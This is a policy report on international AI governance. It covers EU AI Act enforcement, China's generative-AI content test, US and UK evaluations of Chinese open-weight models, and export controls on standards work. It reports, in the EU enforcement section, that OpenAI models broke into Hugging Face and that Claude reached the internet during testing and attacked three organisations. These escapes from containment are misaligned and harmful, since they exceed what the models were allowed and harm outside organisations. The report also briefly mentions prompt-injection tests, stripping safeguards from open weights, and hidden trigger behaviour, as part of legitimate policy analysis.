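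Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus also gives the AI Office powers over most products, such as chatbots, that a developer builds on its own model. These include the power to inspect premises in the EU.

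AISI has no powers comparable to the Commission's, but even the Commission's depend on a model being offered in the European market. The Commission would have had difficulty demanding access to Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic offered it only to American organisations.

The first big test of these powers concerns security breaches that occurred while developers were testing their own models. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for more information, including whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies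 as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The Act may not cover these incidents, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed out in October. It exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers have disputed the Act's reach on this ground. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though the companies could reply that they never meant their tests to reach the real world. The Commission's case would be stronger for any model that was already on sale in Europe when it escaped.

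Enforcement could make technical cooperation harder. The AI Office is both a regulator and a partner in the network's joint tests, so a developer that risks a large fine has a reason to tell it no more than the law requires. Developers might also hesitate to tell AISI about an incident if they think the information will reach the AI Office. There is no public evidence that either has happened, and both companies disclosed the summer's breaches themselves.

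The law also restricts what the AI Office can pass on. The office may use information it collects with its new powers over AI products only for the purposes of the Act. Article 78 separately allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement. AISI and CAISI test models but do not regulate them, so they may not qualify. The Commission might therefore be unable to share a finding about a dangerous model with them, even if it wanted to, unless officials found another legal route or the developer agreed.

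### Foreign test bodies and Article 39

Some high-risk systems need an assessment by a notified body, which is an organisation that an EU country has designated to check products. Article 39 lets a body from outside the EU do this work if its home country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the same requirements as notified bodies or equivalent ones. Its results would then count in the EU without a second assessment.

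The EU has mutual recognition agreements with several countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. These agreements cover particular kinds of product and are older than the Act, so they would probably need new provisions for AI. None is likely to have them yet, because the EU is still setting up its own assessment system and the high-risk rules do not start until December 2027. A foreign testing company can avoid the problem by opening a subsidiary in the EU, as Britain's BSI did in the Netherlands to keep certifying medical devices after Brexit.

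Even with such agreements, Article 39 would cover only a small part of AI testing. Providers themselves assess most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act. Outside assessment is mainly for some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and for products such as medical devices that often need it anyway. The Act does not use notified bodies for general-purpose models, so AISI cannot use Article 39 to have its tests of frontier models accepted by the EU.

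### Does the Act divide standards or spread them?

Critics of the Act say it fragments standards. In the International Bar Association's *Setting the standards for AI*, Robert Dickens, a lawyer at White & Case, describes "very substantial inconsistencies" between new national laws, though he also sees some core principles emerging. Fattahi (2026) argues in *Global Fragmentation of AI Governance and Regulation* that multinational companies cannot build a single compliance programme.

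EN 18286 supports the weaker version of this claim. The Commission says it requested a separate standard because of the Act's requirements, so the law caused the split. But the European standard mostly adds to ISO/IEC 42001 and does not contradict it. A company can follow both with one management system, though it must prepare extra files and tests for the products it sells in Europe.

The opposite claim is that the Act spreads its standards abroad, because global companies find it simpler to follow the strictest rule everywhere. Legal scholars call this the "Brussels effect". Fattahi predicts it too, describing EU requirements as the "de facto ceiling for global operations", but he names no company that has applied them worldwide. He also expects that developers may have to build different models for different jurisdictions, which would be unnecessary if they followed the EU's rules everywhere.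 Meta and Apple have delayed or withheld AI products in Europe, which suggests that some companies would rather treat it as a separate market.

The Code of Practice is also weak evidence for this effect. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks for managing severe risks in 2023, well before the Code existed, and its drafters built on such frameworks. If these companies now follow similar procedures worldwide, that may be due more to their earlier practice than to the Code.

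EN 18286 has spread beyond the EU because members of CEN and CENELEC, including those outside the EU, must adopt European standards as national ones without alteration. Britain's national standards body therefore sells it as BS EN 18286:2026 (BSI, *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026*). British companies can easily use the standard, but Britain has no AI Act under which they would benefit from doing so. Companies that do not sell in the EU may well stay with ISO/IEC 42001.

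Once the high-risk rules apply, companies will probably extend some parts of the European standard worldwide more readily than others. A company usually runs one management system, so training all its staff in the European procedures may be cheaper than keeping two sets. Technical files and product monitoring add costs for each AI system, and a company has much less reason to pay them for products it never sells in Europe.

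## China's model tests and the US tests of Chinese models

The EU's standard for managing AI overlaps enough with the international one for a company to follow both. China's main test for generative AI has much less in common with the tests that Western safety institutes run. The Chinese test mostly checks whether a model produces content that Chinese authorities prohibit, while the institutes measure how much a model could help with hacking or biological weapons, so a model can easily pass one and fail the other. The US government also tests Chinese models, and it can do so without permission because many Chinese developers publish their weights.

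### How a chatbot gets approval in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an official filing for any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots.

The provider first assesses its own training data, model and safeguards. It sends the results and supporting materials, such as its test questions and list of blocked keywords, to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can test the model themselves before the national office decides whether to approve it. A company that builds its service on another company's approved model usually goes through a simpler registration.

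The Interim Measures don't specify a passing score. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, did so in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes it as a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. The committee turned it into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. According to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, the new version has a higher status but is still "recommended", so it is not legally binding. A provider that ignored it would have to persuade the regulator in some other way that its model was safe.

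The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists dozens of organisations that helped draft it, all of them Chinese, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The only other document that providers must use to apply it is a Chinese vocabulary standard, so foreign laboratories have no international test method in it to start from.

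### What the Chinese test measures

The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern individual rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers, which matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical advice.

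The main numerical tests are:

| What testers check | Minimum size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions graded by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable by each method |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 questions on the first two groups of risks | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
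| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Whether the training data is clean | Not applicable | 4,000 items checked by people and 10% of the data by software, for each type of data | At least 96% acceptable by hand and 98% by software |

A model cannot pass the third test by refusing to discuss politics. The questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as gender and health, and the model has to discuss them in a way the graders accept.

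Providers write their own questions and must update them at least once a month. The standard requires at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 for each of the other 14, or 1,130 in total. In a bank of 2,000, the provider can choose what the other 870 cover. Two Chinese companies could both report 92% on quite different questions, so their scores are hard to compare even with each other.

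Compliance may also be uneven. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology think it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete fiercely.

### Passing one test and failing the other

None of the 31 categories mentions hacking or biological weapons. A provider could still include a question about growing a dangerous pathogen, perhaps under national security or harm to people's health. Suppose 20 of its 2,000 questions are of this kind and testers draw 1,000 at random. The sample will include about ten of them. If the model gives detailed instructions for all ten and answers everything else acceptably, it scores 99%, above the pass mark of 90%.

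Even if the model refused all ten, a Western institute would learn little about its abilities. Such a test shows how a model responds to a plain request, but not whether it could break into a network if it had software tools and several hours to work. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how large this gap can be. GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to develop an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to attack a system.

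The reverse could also happen. An American model might be poor at hacking and reliably refuse to help with pathogens, so a Western institute would consider it fairly safe. But it would probably give a factual answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, and it might discuss Taiwanese independence freely. It would fail the Chinese test if it refused only 150 of the 300 questions it is expected to refuse, because the standard requires 285 refusals.

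Some American tests penalise what the Chinese test rewards. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, listed censorship as a possible risk to developers, consumers and national security. Safety institutes can reconcile different scores on a school maths test by matching the test settings, but that would not make the two governments agree on what counts as a good answer about Tiananmen. They have no such disagreement about attacks on hospital networks or the use of smallpox as a weapon, so they could agree much more easily on a common test of those dangers.

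### Labels on AI-generated content

China's rules for labelling AI-generated content are closer to Europe's. The standard GB 45438-2025, mandatory since September 2025, requires a visible or audible label on many kinds of AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Text labels on images, for example, must be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side. The hidden label identifies the content as AI-generated and gives the responsible provider and a reference number.

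Article 50 of the EU AI Act also combines hidden and visible marks. Providers must mark output in a machine-readable way that makes it detectable as artificial, and those who publish deepfakes must disclose them. But the Act itself doesn't prescribe a format or require the mark to identify the provider. Chinese rules also require online platforms to check uploaded files for hidden labels and warn users, while Article 50 applies to the companies that provide or use the AI.

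A company can put both marks in one file, so these rules require extra engineering but do not contradict each other. A common format for the hidden label is technically plausible, but Europeans might object to the provider code and reference number, which could help the authorities trace a file to the person who made it.

### How CAISI tests Chinese models

CAISI began publishing evaluations of Chinese models in 2025. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that includes President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the center's tasks include assessing "adversary" systems, checking them for hidden malicious behaviour, and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

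CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school examinations, to estimate how far behind a Chinese model is. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a points scale on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

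CAISI (2026) used this method on DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The model scored about 800 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 1,260. A 460-point lead multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. CAISI put DeepSeek's model about eight months behind the American frontier.

DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On a public set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. The private test is less likely to have leaked into training data, but DeepSeek cannot inspect it for mistakes. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which the Chinese model did well.

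British results broadly support the American ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The eight-month figure for DeepSeek covers maths, science, programming and reasoning as well as hacking, so it does not conflict with AISI's estimate.

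The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

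In that assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploit development, compared with 21.4% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier. The joint assessment does not explain the difference, which may come from different test settings.

### Criticism of the American tests

An agency charged with securing American dominance has an interest in finding foreign products inferior. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, the agency reported that they lagged in "performance, cost, security and adoption". Adoption figures are useful market information, but they don't show whether a model is safe.

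The later reports are harder to dismiss as propaganda. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. It reported that none of the publicly known attacks it tried could trick GLM-5.2 into following instructions hidden in an email or document. It also reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check its set-up, and used a prompt from Z.ai that raised GLM-5.2's maths results by 5–10%.

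The safeguard tests were still unbalanced. CAISI ran Z.ai's model on CAISI's own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may use in its online service, but tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers encounter. CAISI acknowledges that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results. Its approach makes sense for estimating what a criminal could do with downloaded weights, but it is a poor guide to whether Z.ai's own chatbot is safer than an American one.

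### The House report on Chinese open models

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report by their Republican chairmen on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees had examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the companies used the models for tasks such as customer assistance and coding.

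The committees accept that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. They compare the models' spread to that of Huawei equipment in rural phone networks. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The committees recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American open models that can compete. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described a bill that would similarly promote American models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

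The committees found that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is a reasonable technical worry, since a developer could train a model to misbehave only in response to a rare trigger. But it also means that no test result could fully clear a Chinese model. Mutual recognition of test results between China and the US would then not help companies such as Z.ai, because the objection is to who made the model.

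The committees also cite break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model. This is evidence that capable open models are dangerous, whatever their origin. A criminal could still download a Chinese model if Airbnb were barred from using them, and could misuse an equally capable American open model in the same way.

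### What open weights allow

AISI does not need the developer's consent to test a Chinese model once the weights are public. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and tested it on rented servers. Z.ai, the model's developer, has been on the US Entity List since 2025, but that list restricts what Americans may supply to the company, and CAISI only had to download a public file.

Testers can do more with a downloaded model than with a developer's online service. They can keep the exact version, repeat an experiment months later and see how easily someone could remove the safeguards. Chinese and Western institutes could also run the same test on the same model file and compare scores without sharing anything secret. Chinese institutes can't test the best American models this way, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights private and don't offer the models in mainland China.

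The main drawback is timing. CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 three weeks after the model's release. By then anyone could have copied the model, and Z.ai could no longer recall it, only improve the next one. In August, Z.ai did delay releasing the weights of the next version, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but critics replied that these become harder to enforce once others can alter the model. The House committees estimate that removing such safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing power.

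Access through open weights could also end. The committees say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If Beijing restricted access, AISI would need permission from Chinese companies as well as American ones, and would be much less likely to get it.

### Where the two countries still cooperate

China and the United States both belong to SC 42, the international committee on AI standards, which first met in Beijing in 2018. Experts from both countries have therefore helped agree on the AI vocabulary that Europe adopted from the committee.

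Chinese and Western developers also recognise some of the same severe risks. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. Signatories promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and explain how they would keep their models below it. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, and the EU's Code of Practice both cover loss of human control and help with biological and chemical weapons. However, these documents don't set a common test or threshold for those risks.

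The two governments have begun to discuss testing directly. Their teams held talks on AI alongside trade negotiations in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the AI talks "candid, in-depth and constructive". Days later, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the US version uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese version uses "AI". The White House made its announcement on 25 September, the day after Politico reported that it had asked American companies to keep new models from British testers.

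On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was speaking ahead of a meeting between the two presidents in Shenzhen the following week. Neither country would need to change its laws to meet this modest goal.

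The incident channel is less certain. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments would also have to decide which incidents count and work out whether Chinese rules requiring companies to report software flaws to the state would delay or limit a warning.

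China has also proposed a wider forum. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The United States has shown little interest in such global bodies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that September that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. His objection was to global governance in general, but it would apply at least as strongly to a new organisation based in China. The bilateral dialogue lets the Trump administration discuss risks with Beijing without accepting such a body.

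### Regulation or rivalry

Chinese regulation is clearly why a pass on China's model tests is of little use to AISI or CAISI. The content rules serve political aims that Western governments do not share, so the results would differ from those of Western tests even if relations were excellent. But GB/T 45654 does not stop a Chinese laboratory from also running a hacking test, or from comparing the results with a foreign laboratory's.

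Rivalry better explains why the two countries have no such shared test. If China abolished its content rules, CAISI would still have orders to assess the systems of "adversaries", and the House committees would still distrust models because of who made them. Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 together without a common AI law. They did so a month after an American order had cut off British users of Anthropic's newest models. Their political relationship made the joint test possible. China and the United States have so far agreed only to talk about how they test.

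## US trade restrictions on Huawei and the work of standards bodies

Chinese and American engineers were writing telecommunications standards together long before their governments began to discuss AI testing. On 16 May 2019, the US Commerce Department added the Chinese company Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List, which made that work legally risky. Huawei remained in the bodies that write standards for 5G mobile networks, but companies now needed a licence to share certain information with it. Some companies shared less or stayed away from standards work, and Commerce changed its rules over the next five years to bring them back.

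### How a conversation became an export

The Entity List names foreign organisations that US officials reasonably believe are acting, or may act, against American national security or foreign policy, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022). Supplying Huawei with anything covered by the Export Administration Regulations required a licence that officials would normally refuse. The regulations, which Commerce also used against Anthropic's models in 2026, cover both goods and technology, including technology shared through a drawing, an email or a spoken explanation.

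Engineers spend much of a standards meeting explaining technology to one another. If an American engineer wanted to tell a closed working group that included a Huawei engineer about her company's unpublished method for reducing interference between phone masts, she might have needed a licence once the US added Huawei to its Entity List on 16 May 2019, even if the method was not sensitive enough to need one the day before. The regulations exempt information that the public can obtain and share without restriction, so she could probably have given the same talk without a licence at a meeting open to anyone who paid the fee.

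The listing did not mention standards. A few days later, Commerce issued a temporary licence that allowed work with Huawei on 5G standards, which left companies unsure whether they could work with it on other standards. In June, the American National Standards Institute told Commerce that it believed the listing did not affect open standards work (ANSI, *Notice to Members and Stakeholders*, 2019). Commerce withdrew the 5G permission in August because it considered the existing exemption for public information sufficient (Federal Register, 2019).

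At the same time, the Bureau of Industry and Security published guidance that specifically covered standards work. Its *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities in the Standards Setting or Development* (2019) gave examples of activities that required a licence if they disclosed non-public American technology to a listed organisation. These included joining a closed technical committee, emailing drafts, uploading documents to a members-only website and giving a private demonstration.

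Companies found this hard to apply. Some standards bodies publish their discussions, some publish only the final text and others publish nothing. Participants' employers are also generally unknown, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), so an engineer might not realise that somebody from a listed organisation was present. Breaking the rules can lead to large fines or prison. CSIS's *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities* describes companies that limited or ended their participation for fear of breaking the rules by accident.

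### The IEEE's eleven-day restriction

The IEEE, a New York-based engineering association that publishes both journals and standards, reacted within a week and treated the two differently. In a statement on 22 May, the IEEE (2019) said Huawei's employees could remain members, speak at open conferences and submit papers. But they could not see other people's papers before these were accepted for publication, which in effect barred them from peer review.

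The next day, the association's standards arm decided that Huawei's staff could still attend public meetings, propose technology and vote on it (IEEE Standards Association's *Statement on Participation of BIS Entity List Entity or Individual*). It barred them only from technical discussions in its closed leadership meetings. The same law applied in both cases, but standards meetings were open to the public, while unpublished papers were confidential.

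Chinese scientists protested strongly against the IEEE's restriction on Huawei employees reviewing and editing papers. SCMP's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees* reports that the IEEE lifted the restriction after the US government clarified that export controls did not apply to the IEEE's publishing. Huawei employees could review and edit papers again from 2 June. Huawei's listing prompted the restriction, but the government's clarification means that the law had not required it. The episode is also limited evidence about standards, since the IEEE's public standards meetings stayed open to Huawei throughout.

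### Nokia and the O-RAN Alliance

Nokia did interrupt technical work on a standard two years later, at the O-RAN Alliance, which writes specifications that let mobile operators combine radio equipment from different suppliers. In late August 2021 the Finnish company, which has a large American business, suspended all its technical work there. It said in an email seen by Politico that it had "no choice" because of contributors on the Entity List, according to RCR Wireless' *Nokia pauses work with O-RAN Alliance, citing national security concerns*.

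The companies at issue were Kindroid, Phytium and Inspur. Telecompaper's *Nokia suspends work with O-RAN Alliance on US sanctions concerns* (2021) says all three were on the list. TelecomLead's *Nokia puts its O-RAN Alliance on hold, citing US policy concerns* says only Kindroid and Phytium were on it, and that Inspur was under a Pentagon purchasing ban. Commerce had by then exempted some standards work with Huawei, but the exemption covered none of these companies.

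Nokia returned in September, after the Alliance changed its documents and procedures so that members could take part without breaking US law (TechRadar's *Nokia resumes work with the O-RAN Alliance*). Nokia had blamed the list for its pause and came back once the Alliance had dealt with the legal problem, which is good evidence that the list caused the pause. A standards body was therefore able to repair some of the damage itself while the Chinese companies remained under restriction. The pause lasted only weeks, and there is no sign that it changed a finished specification.

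### How far American participation fell

The Commerce Department eventually accepted that the restrictions had affected far more than Huawei. In its 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that American companies "stopped sharing information and data in international standards bodies" and that these bodies had begun to see the United States as a less suitable place to meet. A regulator has little reason to exaggerate the harm done by its own rules, although by 2024 the bureau was also arguing for a looser rule.

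Its evidence came mainly from consultations. Of the 22 relevant comments on the 2020 rule, 18 were from associations and industry groups, and Commerce received nine more on the 2022 rule. One organisation expected its lawyers to bar it from any meeting that a listed party might attend. Another said that restrictions on sharing kept it from getting timely information about cyber incidents and software flaws. A third warned that listed companies, some of them very large, might keep the flaws they found to themselves if they were shut out. These commenters wanted fewer restrictions, and some were predicting harm that had not yet happened.

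The rules do not count the meetings missed or proposals withheld. A study by the consultancy Strategy Analytics, which Telecoms Tech News reported in 2020, found that Huawei had contributed more to 5G standards overall than any other company. That shows how important a contributor Americans could not talk to, but the study includes work from before the listing, so it cannot show a change. China's own push for influence and the pandemic's travel limits would also have affected who took part. The listing almost certainly reduced American participation, but nobody has shown by how much, or that Chinese companies gained the influence that Americans gave up.

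### The exemptions of 2020, 2022 and 2024

The US Commerce Department tried three times to exempt standards work from its restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) introduced the first exemption 13 months after Huawei was listed. All three exemptions depend on a category that officials call "low-level" technology, which the department either leaves off its control list or controls only for anti-terrorism reasons.

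| | June 2020 | September 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may receive the information | Huawei and 114 affiliates | Organisations listed under the Entity List's main provision | All organisations covered by Commerce's controls on particular users and uses |
| What companies may share | Low-level technology | Low-level technology and software, plus some encryption technology and software | The same as in 2022 |
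| For what work | Writing or revising a standard in a recognised type of standards organisation | Developing, adopting or applying a voluntary standard that is meant for publication | The same, plus mandatory standards and standards already published |
| Legal effect | No Entity List licence needed | No Entity List licence needed | Export regulations do not apply |

The 2020 exemption allowed companies to again tell Huawei much of what they could before May 2019. But a typical meeting might include several listed organisations, and an engineer who could legally speak to Huawei might break the law if Phytium was also present. Light Reading's *O-RAN Alliance made safer for US firms in controversial new rules* (2022) attributes Nokia's pause to this uncertainty.

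In 2022 the Commerce Department stopped trying to define a standards organisation and instead exempted standards work wherever it took place. It described the exemption as covering everyone on the Entity List, but since June 2020 it had added more than 400 organisations under provisions that the exemption did not cover. Companies also had to watch for unlisted military users and for participants from Russia and Belarus. Commenters cited the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency where American and Russian regulators both work on air safety. Some of its standards become mandatory in national law, and the exemption applied only to voluntary standards.

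The 2024 rule solved most of these problems by taking qualifying standards work out of the export regulations. Qualifying work includes conformity assessment, so companies can discuss whether a product meets a published standard. A standards body may charge for its standards or for membership, as long as any interested member of the public can buy them. This should help the AI committee SC 42, which sells most of its finished texts.

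Companies still have to classify the technology they plan to discuss. More sensitive technology needs a licence even in a standards meeting, and low-level technology may need one too if nobody intends to publish the result. Some commenters had asked Commerce to also exempt general exchanges about new threats and industry trends. The final definition still requires a connection to a standard, so it is unclear how far it protects discussions of a software flaw when those discussions may not lead to a standard.

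### Security and influence

The argument for limiting listed companies' role in standards bodies is that participation gives them early knowledge and a say in how networks operate. Strand Consult, a telecommunications consultancy, counted 44 Chinese members of the O-RAN Alliance that were state-owned or had military ties. TelecomLead's article notes that members, including these companies, exchange new specifications every six months. It concludes that Chinese state influence in the Alliance is "essentially impossible to limit". Such influence would be awkward for the US government, which hoped that open radio equipment would reduce its allies' dependence on Chinese suppliers.

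The Entity List made Nokia leave the Alliance but did not remove any Chinese company. Kindroid and Phytium could still receive specifications from everyone else, and had one fewer competitor to oppose them. A rule that drives out non-Chinese companies increases Chinese influence, and preventing early access to specifications has limited benefit when the Alliance will publish them anyway. The security argument is much stronger for advanced technology that a company does not intend to publish, most of which remains controlled under the 2024 rule.

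Governments could instead exclude Chinese companies from standards bodies, but China might then develop rival standards. The Telecommunications Industry Association warned that the system "might split into pieces" even under the controls then in place, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Export Controls Contributing to Proliferation of Chinese Tech Standards, Industry Says* (2021). The association represents companies that profit from common standards, but the Commerce Department similarly judged that losing American influence was a greater threat to national security than the limited release of low-level technology.

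China's influence in standards bodies is easy to overstate. Kerry notes that Western governments had long urged China to work on international standards instead of imposing its own, so its growing presence is partly what they asked for. He adds that representatives of EU countries hold most of the secretariat posts in ISO and the IEC. China would therefore not automatically control those bodies if the United States were absent.

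### Chinese AI organisations on the list

In 2025 Commerce extended the list to prominent AI developers, adding Z.ai in January and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit research institute, in March. It cited their support for China's military modernisation. Both had taken part in international work on AI safety. Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments, and the academy had helped host a March 2024 meeting in Beijing where Chinese and Western scientists proposed limits on dangerous AI development.

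The listings did not cancel Z.ai's commitments or bar either organisation from standards meetings. American companies can discuss low-level technology with them while drafting an AI standard for publication. Working with them privately on AI safety is harder. Suppose OpenAI finds a new way to make chatbots ignore their safeguards, and it also works on Z.ai's models. OpenAI could publish the method, but criminals would read about it too. If it sent Z.ai a confidential report with technical details and code, it might need a licence. Z.ai could send OpenAI the same report without one, because the Entity List does not restrict imports, but OpenAI might then need a licence to reply in detail.

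Joint testing would raise the same problem if the testers planned to keep their methods secret, as they often do for hacking tests. There is little evidence so far that this has stopped any AI cooperation. In 2022 the Commerce Department asked whether its exemption was adequate for AI standards, and its 2024 summary of the replies contains no examples from AI.

A wider rule could affect more Chinese organisations. In September 2025 Commerce extended its controls to companies owned 50% or more by listed organisations, but that November it suspended the change until 9 November 2026. It has since extended the suspension until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). If the rule returns, it should not affect standards work that already falls outside the export regulations, but American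 companies would have to investigate who owns each Chinese partner in private testing or exchanges of code.

The extension appears to be part of a trade bargain. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links it to the truce between the two countries. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports that China at the same time extended its own suspension of measures against certain American companies for two months, citing an agreement reached in trade talks. Whether American AI companies must check their Chinese partners' owners next year may therefore depend on negotiations that have little to do with AI safety.

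## Laws on who must be told of software flaws and AI incidents

The American exemption for standards work does not clearly cover a private warning about a software flaw. Engineers often send such warnings abroad, because a program written in one country usually runs in many others. Since 2013, governments have made rules about who may and who must receive these warnings. They are now making similar rules for reports of AI systems acting without permission.

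### How researchers report a flaw

Most security researchers follow a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker could use, tells the software's maker privately. The maker confirms the flaw and writes a patch, and the two then publish the details so that users know why they should install it. The researcher usually sets a deadline in case the maker does nothing. Google's Project Zero normally gives 90 days. Two international standards, ISO/IEC 29147 and ISO/IEC 30111, describe how to receive and handle such reports, so a researcher in Seoul and a company in Munich can follow the same procedure without any agreement between their governments.

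The private stage is the risky one because, until a patch exists, anyone who hears of the flaw can use it or leak it. The finder and the maker therefore have good reason to tell as few people as possible. Governments want to know anyway. They could protect their own networks sooner, but their intelligence agencies might also use the flaw to spy, and a foreign maker can't easily tell which will happen.

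### Export controls on hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among some 40 countries, including the United States, Japan and most EU members, on which weapons and sensitive technologies need export licences. Each member writes its own rules. The members were worried about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments, so in December 2013 they added controls related to "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences to take data or run an attacker's commands.

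The new controls covered the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. The control on technology caused most of the trouble for researchers. A good report of a flaw explains how to defeat a program's protections, often with working code as proof, so it can closely resemble technology for developing intrusion software.

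The US Commerce Department published a draft rule in May 2015 that would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. Google objected that it might need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, because its engineers discuss flaws across many countries by email, in bug-tracking systems and in person. The department received more than 200 comments, many critical. It never put the draft into force, so American researchers were mostly describing harm they expected.

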